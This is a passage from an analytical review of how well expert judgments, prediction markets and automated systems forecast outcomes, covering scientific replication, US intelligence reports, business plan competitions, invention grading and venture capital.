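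Gordon and colleagues tested this on the 103 early findings. Those with p-values of 0.005 or lower replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28%. At these rates, a rule predicting success only for the first group would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The market prices were still more informative, correlating with outcomes at 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories. Converting the prices into yes-or-no forecasts at a cutoff of 0.50 removes much of that advantage, because the prices were too high on average.

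The COVID-19 study allows a more direct comparison because its organisers set each market's starting price from the p-value alone: 0.80 for p-values up to 0.001, 0.40 for those up to 0.01, and 0.30 for anything higher. These starting prices correctly predicted the results for 76% of the 29 claims. After an average of 16 people had traded on each claim, the final prices were correct for 69%. The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

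Sample size should help predict replication even when the p-value is known. A study of 40 people needs a correlation of about 0.40 to reach p = 0.01, while a study of 1,000 people needs only 0.08. Effects as large as 0.40 are rare in social science, so the small study's result is more likely to be an overestimate due to chance. But statistical models that used features such as sample size and effect size correctly classified about 70% of findings from the early projects, which is no better than the rule based on p-values alone.

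Statistical evidence also seems to help people who know little about a field. In an experiment described in the COVID-19 study, members of the public and first-year students predicted whether 27 findings from the early projects would replicate. Those who read only a plain description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told the strength of the statistical evidence were right 67% of the time, about as often as the experts in the pooled surveys.

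A funder or editor who wants a quick check on published findings could therefore start with p-values and sample sizes, and ask people only when they know something the statistics leave out. Research plans cannot be checked this way because they have no results to analyse.

### Machine forecasts

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems. One team ran prediction markets in which programs traded, and the other two analysed features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems modestly matched the overall pattern of human judgments but could not tell claims that replicated from those that did not.

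Their training may explain part of this failure. SCORE had thousands of human judgments but few replication outcomes, so the teams designed their systems to predict what experts would say. Suppose expert judgments correlate with outcomes at 0.45, and a system's scores correlate with the expert judgments at 0.5. If the system has no other information about the outcomes, its scores will correlate with them at only 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23. The correlation could be even lower if the system learned mainly to copy the experts' shared biases. The systems also came from a programme that began in 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current AI models.

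In the Predicting Replicability Challenge, described earlier, which the Center for Open Science (COS) ran in 2025 and 2026, newer methods were trained and tested on replication outcomes. In the first round, teams received hundreds of earlier replication results for training and, for each of 132 new claims, a short text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value (COS, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025).

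No team beat a constant forecast of 50% in that round. The simple p-value rule would have given a Brier score of about 0.20 if it had separated these claims as well as it had separated the 103 early findings. Either p-values were less informative for these claims or the teams used them badly. The first explanation is plausible because SCORE covered many studies of large existing datasets, in which even a tiny effect can have a very low p-value.

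For the second round, COS let the teams train on the first round's outcomes. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the competition, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median share of correct predictions from 51% to 63%. The best models roughly matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. An AUC of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, well below the 0.45 for SCORE's human forecasters, although the people and the models judged different sets of claims.

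Some of the improvement may have come from learning about SCORE in particular, because both rounds used claims from that programme. Calibration worsened in the third round, when COS used replications from a separate project on health behaviour. Of those claims, 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. A model trained on one field's replications may therefore need outcomes from another field before its probabilities are usable there.

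After the second round, COS wrote in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of assessing research. If half of the claims replicate and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.20 requires a correlation of about 0.45 between forecasts and outcomes. SCORE's human forecasters would roughly meet this target if their probabilities were well calibrated. In August 2026 COS promised a fuller analysis of all three rounds for the autumn, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

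Brian Nosek, the executive director of COS, told The New York Times (2026) in April that AI forecasts had some predictive value but were not accurate enough to use on their own. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will score computer models on how well they predict the results of randomised trials that they have not seen. Its organisers cite research suggesting that large language models already forecast the results of survey experiments at least as well as people do.

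### Markets that mix people and machines

Machines might still help if people traded alongside them. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues tested this on 30 SCORE claims from six fields in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). They trained simple trading programs on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper. Each program represented one past replication and bought "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts on papers that resembled it. In April 2023, researchers from the relevant fields traded alongside these programs in 12-hour markets.

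Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets generally matched or beat the programs alone, except in marketing and education. The average absolute error across the six fields was 0.45 for the hybrids and 0.47 for the programs. But the programs' prices were all between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that every claim would replicate. That prediction was right for 17 of the 30 claims, while the hybrid markets were right for 16. Ranking the claims by final price gives an AUC of about 0.65 for the hybrids and 0.62 for the programs, a negligible difference with so few claims.

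For 15 of the claims, in economics, sociology and psychology, a separate group of researchers traded without any programs. Their prices were on the correct side of 0.50 for nine claims, compared with seven for the hybrids and eight for the programs. Their average error was 0.44, slightly lower than the hybrids' 0.45. So there is no evidence yet that combining people with these programs is better than asking people alone. These programs are much simpler than current language models, which might contribute more.

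### Replication and other kinds of credibility

A finding can replicate and still be unimportant, or rest on a mistaken interpretation that the replication repeats. SCORE measured two other kinds of credibility. For 143 papers, researchers reran the original analysis on the original data, and 74% gave at least approximately the same result. For another 100 papers, several analysts each chose their own reasonable way to analyse the original data. About 74% of these new analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

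Abatayo and colleagues (2026) combined the evidence from across SCORE and, according to the Center for Open Science, found that papers' results on these tests were only weakly related, so a single score would probably summarise them poorly. Noise probably weakens these relations, since a single replication is an imperfect test of a claim. Even so, someone with a good forecast of whether a finding will replicate still needs to check separately whether the analysis was sound.

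## Ratings of intelligence analysis and the accuracy of its forecasts

US intelligence agencies grade the reasoning in their reports, and separate research scores the accuracy of the forecasts. The two are usually not combined, so there is little published evidence on whether well-reasoned reports contain more accurate forecasts.

### What a rater checks

The grading system grew out of two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and approved revisions in 2015 and 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *ICD 203* makes analysts responsible for "excellence, integrity,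 and rigor" in their thinking. Under its nine standards of "tradecraft", or analytic method, a report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain its uncertainties
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader and what it implies
6. argue clearly and logically
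7. explain whether and why its judgments have changed
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where appropriate

According to Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, ODNI evaluators grade a random sample of reports each year. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard and then agree on a score, which a third grader reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar system. Its graders come from a different division than the report's authors, so they may not be experts on the subject.

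The 26-page rating guide is not public, but van Gelder, an Australian researcher who has worked with it, described it in a 2019 blog post. To grade the analysis of alternatives, for example, a rater checks whether the report identifies plausible alternative hypotheses and discusses matters such as their assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests. The rater has to think the alternatives through to do this properly, so van Gelder suspects that rating a report can be as hard as writing it.

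The guide's levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how a judgment is worded, not whether it was right. ODNI's evaluators normally skip this standard because accuracy is hard to establish. Riehle found one exception, a review of reports from 2015, in which 87% of the agencies' judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. The same review classed 45% of judgments as unclear. The accuracy rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, because an office can be right nearly every time if it forecasts only obvious events.

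### How well raters agree

Van Gelder belonged to SWARM, a University of Melbourne project funded by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. For the project, 15 people used a slightly shortened version of the scale to rate 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The raters held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities and had marked essays before. None had used the scale, so they spent two hours practising together and settling differences in how they interpreted it.

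A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which counts as poor but is higher than the 0.18 to 0.29 for the Norwegian grant reviewers. Averaging ratings raised reliability to 0.61 for three raters and 0.90 for all fifteen. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters would have. Real reports may be harder to rate, because the invented problems came with all the information needed to solve them.

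These figures set only an upper limit on how well the ratings could predict accuracy, and the true correlation could still be zero. By the square-root rule, one rater's scores could correlate with accuracy at no more than about 0.60, and the average of three raters' scores at no more than about 0.78.

Raters can also agree for bad reasons. Some of the 15 complained afterwards that the scale gave credit for headings and for obvious but poorly done attempts to separate facts from assumptions. One recalled a report that scored highly even though it didn't address the question. Van Gelder calls this "box-ticking" and thinks tired or bored raters are especially prone to it.

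In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had untrained postgraduates rate 27 reports. Their scores correlated at 0.29 with those of SWARM members, whom the study treated as experts. A second group practised on a sample report for 45 minutes before rating 13 of the 27, and the correlation rose to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues attribute the increase to the training, but they had picked those 13 reports because the first group disagreed about them most, so agreement would probably have improved somewhat anyway. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.61 is also wide, from about 0.10 to 0.87. Both sets of scores judged the same finished reports, so even a much more precise result would show only concurrent validity, meaning that the ratings agree with each other, and not that they predict later outcomes.

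### Does good reasoning lead to accurate forecasts?

Marcoci and colleagues say Directive 203 assumes that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two assumptions and left the third for a later study. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called the agencies' reliance on it a "massive institutional bet". They also quote Immerman (2011), who wrote that a small set of studies seemed to show a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues did not have access to those studies, so it is unclear how large the correlation was or how the researchers measured accuracy.

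Riehle was still asking in 2025 whether reports with better grades are more successful. A senior Defense Intelligence Agency official said in 2010 that the agency's reports were steadily improving against the standards, but that does not show that their forecasts improved. Riehle also cites Thorburn and colleagues (2023), who concluded that the ratings are not a valid measure of analytic rigour.

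Ratings should correlate somewhat with accuracy, because an analyst who considers alternatives and states uncertainties should be less likely to make an overconfident forecast. But a total score also includes marks for charts and for relevance to the reader, which have little to do with whether a forecast comes true. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, think it reasonable to assume that better tradecraft makes estimates more accurate, but also plausible that analysts with excellent tradecraft could produce inaccurate ones. They object to listing accuracy among the tradecraft standards because testing whether the two are related requires measuring them separately.

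ODNI probably has the data to test whether ratings of analysis predict its accuracy. In 2008 the official in charge of analysis said ODNI had ratings of thousands of reports, and about 194 would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and accuracy. Another test could use forecasting competitions, with raters grading forecasters' written reasons before anyone knew the outcomes. ODNI has sponsored competitions that gathered hundreds of thousands of predictions. The SWARM project could also have checked whether highly rated reports reached the right answer more often, because its invented problems had known solutions, although solving a self-contained puzzle is easier than forecasting a war.

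### Scoring forecasts made in words

Intelligence analysts rarely give numerical probabilities in their reports. They write that something is "likely" or that they "cannot rule out" an attack. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) describes a way to score such statements. Several readers infer a probability from the report alone, and the researchers average their estimates. Subject experts who have not seen the forecasts then judge whether each event happened.

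One example is a 2007 estimate that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers inferred probabilities of 70% to 85% that this would prove correct, averaging 79%. One expert later judged the forecast definitely false, which would give it a squared error of 0.62. A second expert could not say whether it was true. Some phrases are too vague to score even in hindsight, and if readers infer very different probabilities from a forecast, its audience probably learned little from it.

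Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 144 forecasts from ten publications, eight from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR and two declassified US estimates. Of the 34 forecasts that readers put at about 80%, 82% came true. Of the 15 they put at 60%, 7 came true. Across all levels, stated certainty and observed frequency differed by about ten percentage points, mostly because the forecasts were slightly overconfident. The seven levels of certainty correlated with the observed frequencies at 0.89, but that figure comes from group averages, which hide most of the errors in individual forecasts.

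An easier method is to assign each word a fixed number. The agencies had defined a scale of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest spacing them evenly, so that each covers about 14 percentage points and "likely" means about 65%. That is close to the 69% that people typically take the word to mean, according to a review of 20 studies.

Mandel and Barnes (2014) used a similar coding for forecasts by Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa. According to Riehle, 5% of the time the analysts wrongly forecast that an event would not happen, and 7% of the time they wrongly forecast that one would. Their calibration error was 0.016, a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An earlier Canadian study found an error of 0.014. These are good results, but they cover only forecasts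 clear enough to score. Riehle says 80% were, while Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the researchers scored 1,943 of 2,897 forecasts, or 67%. The analysts were also better calibrated on easier questions.

### Highly regarded reports against a prediction market

The US agencies have also run a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts trade with points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's accuracy with that of 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of experts from several agencies, and the reports had a reputation for high quality. Stastny and Lehner turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts then inferred the forecasts' probabilities from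 the reports, though no report was read by all five.

The probabilities inferred from the reports missed the outcome by an average of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Calculated from the groups in the published calibration table, the AUC is roughly 0.67 for the reports' forecasts and 0.82 for the market's, which correspond to correlations with the outcome of about 0.24 and 0.50. With so few events, either AUC could easily be off by 0.1. The probabilities inferred from the reports were also too high. Of the 24 events they put at around 70%, only a third happened. The reports' average squared error was about 0.22, compared with about 0.14 for the market. Giving every event a 0% chance would have produced an error of 0.18, lower than the reports'.

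The market's lead was just as large on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vaguer wording as on those with stricter definitions. The stricter questions may have been an unfair test of the reports, because a stricter definition makes an event less likely. For example, "widespread fighting" in a report might be defined in the question as a clash that killed at least 100 people within a week.

The market also had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead shrank with the delay, from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest, and it should have grown if newer information explained it. Stastny and Lehner also asked the readers what each report implied in light of current events, which reduced the reports' error only from 0.416 to 0.394.

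In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argues that the study measured the five readers instead of the reports. Each reader gave a personal forecast just before inferring the report's forecast, and the two correlated at 0.52. The readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, while the forecasts they inferred from the reports scored 0.252. Mandel reasons that if individuals working alone could match the market, its lead over the reports may not be due to the wisdom of crowds. Traders also chose which questions to forecast, whereas the reports usually covered assigned topics.

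A well-informed reader and a good report should often agree, so the correlation of 0.52 does not prove contamination. Stastny and Lehner had checked for it more directly by comparing people who read the same report. A reader's inference fell on the same side of the group's average as the reader's own opinion 61% of the time, which suggests a modest bias. The readers' tie with the market depends on the measure, since their average absolute error was 0.371, well above the market's 0.302.

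But Mandel is right that the inferences were noisy. For 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points. Such noise would make even a good report look inaccurate. The noise is also a fault of the reports, since policymakers had to interpret the same words.

Mandel also reports that the readers' final forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly better than the market's, with a Brier score of 0.150. This figure may be a mistake, because its reported standard deviation, 0.355, is almost the largest possible for scores with that average and would mean that nearly every final forecast was close to 0% or 100%. In Stastny and Lehner's own analysis, reading the report made forecasts more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

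In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's, and 32 of those changes were improvements. When readers moved towards the report's forecast, only 72 of 153 changes were improvements. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned something from the analysis besides its conclusion, which would mean that a report's reasoning can be useful even when its forecast is wrong. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the 37 changes were downward. About 82% of the events never happened, so lowering a probability was usually right, and readers would have improved their forecasts about as often without learning anything from the report.

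The study shows that highly regarded reports can contain forecasts that are poorly calibrated, or too vague for experienced readers to agree on what they mean. It cannot show whether better-rated reports were more accurate, because all 41 had good reputations and nobody compared their grades.

### Whether accuracy is the right standard

Lehner and colleagues report that when they raised the idea of scoring forecasts for accuracy, analysts typically objected that this was either impossible or undesirable.

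One reason is that a warning can prevent the event it describes. Riehle recounts that when General Martin Herem became commander of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, he told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job, because critics would blame intelligence both for missing a war and for issuing a warning that deterred one. Lehner and colleagues reply that researchers can test this hypothesis by having independent judges sort forecasts by whether they probably influenced events, then comparing the accuracy of the groups. They saw no sign of the problem in their own data, but most of those data came from commercial publications, which governments may be less likely to act on than classified warnings.

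Analysts also say that a useful warning has to come early, while the event is still improbable, which is compatible with scoring. If analysts give 20 threats a 10% chance each and two materialise, the warnings were perfectly calibrated. Scoring penalises only analysts who exaggerate the probability to get attention.

Another objection is that a forecast can be wrong despite sound analysis, or right despite poor analysis. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that this is true of any single forecast. But looking at many forecasts can separate analysts' skill from luck, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds will lose over many hands. Some scholars argue that every intelligence question is unique, so patterns across questions are meaningless. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that this is the reason to measure judgment, because if the same question came up repeatedly, the agencies could calculate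 the probability from past results and would not need an analyst's opinion.

They accept that scores from different subjects are not comparable. Someone who correctly gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who correctly gives the top card of a shuffled deck a 1-in-13 chance of being an ace will average 0.07. Neither forecaster could do better, so an agency should compare only analysts who work on similar problems.

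Forecast scores also leave out events that nobody forecast. In 1951 British intelligence reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and found only three incorrect, but it had failed to foresee the Berlin Blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts record every scenario they consider along with its probability, so that an agency can later check whether they had considered an event that surprised it.

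The usual alternative to scoring is for experts to review their own work. Lehner and colleagues distrust this because people misremember their forecasts. In Tetlock's research, political experts recalled giving probabilities 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than those they had given. Vague wording makes this easier, since an analyst who wrote that something "may" occur can feel vindicated either way. Lehner and colleagues therefore expected analysts to be much less accurate than they believed. The ten publications were instead reasonably well calibrated, and Lehner and colleagues cite this as a reason to measure accuracy instead of making assumptions about it.

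An accurate forecast may still be of little use to policymakers. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence and national security officials about the prediction market and the obstacles to its use. They examined, among other possibilities, whether analysts and policymakers doubt that accurate probabilities help with major decisions. In October 1990, a US estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle reports that it had little effect on policy, partly because senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The estimate also said that the United States could do little to keep the country together. Friedman and Zeckhauser would score such an estimate as accurate and record its influence separately, because an agency that combined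 the two could not tell whether it needed better forecasts or more attentive readers.

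## Assessments of business plans and policy programmes

Anyone judging a business plan has to predict what its authors will do and how customers, competitors and lenders will respond. Correlations between expert assessments of such plans and later results have ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

In 2011, Nigeria's YouWiN! competition offered grants averaging almost $50,000 to people aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a business. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores for the business plans with the state of the firms three years later. The 20 judges were business experts who knew local conditions. They read anonymised plans averaging 13,000 words and marked them on ten criteria, including the overall chance of success. They typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan.

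The organisers awarded 480 grants to high-scoring plans and 720 at random among the remaining semi-finalists. Because the money itself helped firms survive and grow, McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately, with more than 1,050 firms in each group.

Among non-winners, the scores had small negative associations with survival, employment, sales and profits, none distinguishable from zero. Among winners, higher scores predicted higher employment but none of the other outcomes. The scores explained about 2% of the variance in employment, and the link weakened after adjusting for grant size. The samples were large enough to usually detect a correlation of 0.09. Outcomes also varied enough between firms for good judgment to be detectable. Among non-winners, a firm at the 90th percentile of employment had 13 times as many workers as one at the 10th.

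Simple alternatives predicted firms' survival better than the judges' scores did. McKenzie and Sansone tested several methods on a fifth of the non-winners, which they had set aside. Predicting that every firm would survive was right 58.8% of the time, and the judges' scores did not improve on that. Predictions based on the owner's score on a short puzzle test of abstract reasoning were right 67.1% of the time. Accuracy was 64% to 67% for models that economists built from a few characteristics, such as age, gender, ability and industry, and 60% to 66% for three machine-learning methods with 566 possible predictors. The comparison slightly overstates the puzzle test's advantage, because the owners took the test after they had applied, and because the best of seven single predictors will look good partly by luck in a sample of about 200 firms. No method was very accurate, and even the best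 explained at most 13% of the variance in sales and profits for non-winners and less than 4% for winners.

McKenzie and Sansone considered several possible reasons for the judges' failure. The plans were anonymous, so the judges did not know the owners' age and gender, but models without that information still beat them. The judges' scores were also no more informative at the bottom of the range, so the judges were not better at spotting bad plans than good ones.

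Noise in the marks is another possible reason, as each plan seems to have had only one judge. A second team re-marked 204 plans and gave almost the same average mark, but that doesn't show that the judges agreed on individual plans. If one judge's marks had a reliability of 0.25, similar to that of the Norwegian grant reviewers, the observed correlation would be half the underlying one. Combining marks from several judges might then have shown a weak link that single marks did not.

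### Grades for inventions

Experts did much better at the Canadian Innovation Centre, which advised inventors for a fee. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) describe its procedure in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on an idea and compared it with similar ones in a library of past reviews. The analyst rated 37 characteristics, such as profitability and development risk, and then agreed with colleagues on an overall grade from A to E. In a later telephone survey, researchers asked the inventors whether they had ever sold the product. Those who had sold it took about a year and a half on average to reach the market.

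Of 559 ideas graded between 1989 and 1993, 11% reached the market. The rate was 71% for ideas graded A, 24% for B, 20% for C, 4% for D and 1% for E. The grades had an AUC of 0.81, and a split between A–C and D–E had a correlation of 0.38 with reaching the market. The correlation is that low partly because few ideas succeeded, and it would be about 0.53 with the same AUC and a 50% success rate.

The grades were much less informative in a second sample of 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001. Of the ideas graded B, 17% reached the market, compared with 21% of those graded C and 7% of those graded D. The analysts' forecasts were correct for 81% of the ideas, which Åstebro and Koehler describe as still accurate, but predicting failure every time would have been correct for 91%. The published counts give an AUC of about 0.60 and a correlation of about 0.15, both lower than in the first sample. The analysts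 had given more than four-fifths of these ideas a D and only two an A, so the grades could not distinguish most of the ideas from one another.

The same caution applies to *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006), which modelled the analysts' reasoning as a count of an idea's good and bad ratings. The rule correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in a later sample, but around nine in ten of the ideas in Åstebro and Koehler's data failed, so predicting failure for every idea in that data would have been right about 90% of the time.

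The inventors knew their grades, so some may have given up because they got a D, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found this effect to be small. Returns on the products that reached the market also suggest that the grades were informative. The median return was 26% for ideas graded A or B, −13% for C and −29% for D. Discouragement does not easily explain why inventors who ignored the advice to stop lost more money.

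### Mentors and investors

*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) keeps evaluations from affecting outcomes by using data from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The service sent a short summary of each new venture to about 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. The summary described the product and its customers but included little about the founders. Each mentor decided independently whether to volunteer, and about 4.5% did. Founders never learned how many had volunteered, and the service usually assigned two to four mentors regardless of that number.

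Of 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4% had achieved regular sales by the summer of 2014. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest was 5.4 percentage points more likely to do so, or 3.8 points after adjustment for features such as industry and patents. These differences correspond to correlations of about 0.13 and 0.09.

The link came almost entirely from hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, and was strongest for ventures based on academic research or with intellectual property. Scott and colleagues found no evidence that mentors could identify which ventures would succeed in consumer products, web services or business software, although nearly two-thirds of the ventures were outside the research-heavy industries. The later journal version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, reports the same split among 537 ventures.

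Professional investors reject most of the companies they see, and researchers rarely learn which ones. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago venture capital firm that considered more than 8,000 young companies between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored 366 of them on team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how the companies had done by March 2024.

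| Companies in the US Midwest | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Scored, no investment | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Scored, investment | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

Among scored companies, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.2 between the firm's decision to invest and the company raising at least $10 million. The investment may have helped companies raise that much, but it cannot explain the gap between the top two rows, since the firm invested in neither group.

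Most of these outcomes are themselves expert opinions, because a company raises money when other investors like it. Even the "failed" column depends partly on funding, because it includes companies that had raised nothing since 2020 and had not been bought. A profitable company that needed no investors would therefore count as a failure. Funding is still a useful proxy for returns. The firm's investments in companies that went on to raise at least $10 million had a median value of three times the money invested, compared with one times for its other investments. But the values of investments in companies that nobody has yet bought presumably depend on what later investors were willing to pay.

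The firm's team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but after adjustment for the other scores it did not predict larger sums or survival. The product score predicted funding of at least $25 million and a lower failure rate. Jang and Kaplan infer that investors give too much weight to founders. Perhaps the team score mainly predicted which companies other early investors would like. But only about 27 of the scored companies raised $25 million, and a true correlation of 0.1 would go undetected about half the time in a sample of this size, so the team may still matter somewhat for later success.

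Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, measured outcomes by financial returns instead. A large, successful venture capital firm gave them the scores its partners had assigned when they first invested in each company. The correlation between the scores and the eventual return multiple was only 0.1, and investments that returned more than three times their cost had scored no differently from those that lost money. The data cover only funded companies, so range restriction probably weakened the correlation. Scott and colleagues likewise found no link between mentors' interest in a venture and its sales among ventures that had raised money from professional investors.

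Kerr and colleagues also report that about 55% of venture-backed American start-ups lost money, while 6% produced around half of all gross returns. They take this as evidence that investors cannot recognise the next Google in advance. The figures are also compatible with considerable skill. If one start-up in a hundred were a great success, 94% of the investments made by someone who chose six times better than chance would still not be great successes.

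### Why some experts predicted better than others

| Judgment | Outcome | Delay | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention grades, 1989–1993 (Åstebro and Koehler) | Any sales | About 1.5 years on average | 0.38 |
| Invention grades, 1994–2001 (Åstebro and Koehler) | Any sales | Not stated | 0.15 |
| Decision to invest after scoring (Jang and Kaplan) | At least $10 million raised | 2–9 years | 0.20 |
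| Mentors' interest (Scott and colleagues) | Regular sales | 2–9 years | 0.13 |
| Partners' scores, funded companies only (Kerr and colleagues) | Return multiple | Until exit | 0.10 |
| Competition judges' scores (McKenzie and Sansone) | Survival, sales, profits | 3 years | About 0 |

Some outcomes are harder to predict than others. An engineer can often see that an invention will not work or that a similar product is already on sale, and either makes any sales unlikely. Profits three years later depend on many decisions that nobody has made when a judge reads the plan.

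Scott and colleagues suggest that plans also differ in how long they last. A medical device based on a patent will probably reach the market in roughly its original form. A software company can test an idea cheaply and replace it within months, so a mentor who correctly judged the original idea may have learned little about the product the company eventually sells.

Specialist knowledge seems to matter less than one might expect. In research-heavy industries, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in other industries predicted sales, while interest from those in the venture's own industry did not. The whole difference may be due to averaging over a larger group rather than to outsiders' better judgment. An average venture had about 110 outside mentors and only 30 insiders, and so few volunteered that the measure of insiders' interest usually rested on one or two people.

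It may also help explain why mentors who read a short summary outperformed judges who read 13,000 words. But the two studies also differ in country, industry and outcome, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. According to McKenzie and Sansone, Fafchamps and Woodruff found that expert panels in a Ghanaian business plan competition had some ability to predict growth.

An investor who cannot predict which plans will work can still pay to test them. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so funding it outright loses $10 on average. If a preliminary test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, the project would then be worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after costs. A good result happens one time in ten, so the test is worth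 buying at any price below $89. Venture capital firms do something similar when they start with a small investment and add money only if early results are good.

### Predicting the size of an effect and ranking the options

Governments and charities often have to choose among programmes before a trial has shown which ones work. Predicting how large the effects will be is a different ability from predicting which programme will do best. The average squared error of a set of forecasts mixes the two:

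average squared error = (m_f − m_r)² + (s_f − s_r)² + 2 s_f s_r (1 − r)

Here m_f and m_r are the averages of the forecasts and the results, s_f and s_r are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose three tutoring programmes raise test scores by 2, 4 and 6 points. A forecaster who predicts 4 points for each has a mean squared error of 2.7 but doesn't help a school choose among them. Another who predicts 12, 14 and 16 has a mean squared error of 100 but ranks the programmes perfectly. The first forecaster is more useful to a school deciding whether tutoring is worth its cost, and the second to one that has already decided to buy it.

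DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 treatments, including different rates of pay and psychological incentives, would affect people's effort on a task. The average expert forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of individual forecasts. As a group, experts were more accurate than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Experts' accuracy did not correlate with their academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar settings.

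In a follow-up described by Chicago Booth Review, DellaVigna and Pope recruited different kinds of participants and replaced button-pushing with a coding exercise, yet obtained similar results. The original outcome was therefore probably not specific to one experiment. Forecasting a short task is still easier in one respect than forecasting a policy programme, because the experimenters control how each treatment is delivered. Forecasters of a new school programme also have to allow for teachers who change it or never use it.

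The Canadian invention analysts showed the opposite pattern in the earlier period. They ranked ideas well, but 70% of the ideas they graded A, B or C never sold. Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts were too optimistic because they concentrated on each idea's merits and neglected how rarely inventions succeed. The analysts had little chance to learn the success rate, since they followed up past ideas mainly by clipping newspaper articles. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because a C meant only that returns would probably be modest, and none of the grades came with a probability. But an inventor needs a probability when deciding whether to spend his savings. The Centre could have kept its grades and also told each client how often ideas with the same grade had reached the market, updating those rates as it learned of new outcomes.

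A grant programme that ranks firms perfectly by future success may still fund the wrong ones. Suppose one firm has a 90% chance of surviving with a grant and 85% without, while another has a 60% chance with a grant and 20% without. An investor would do better to choose the first firm, but a grant raises the second firm's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

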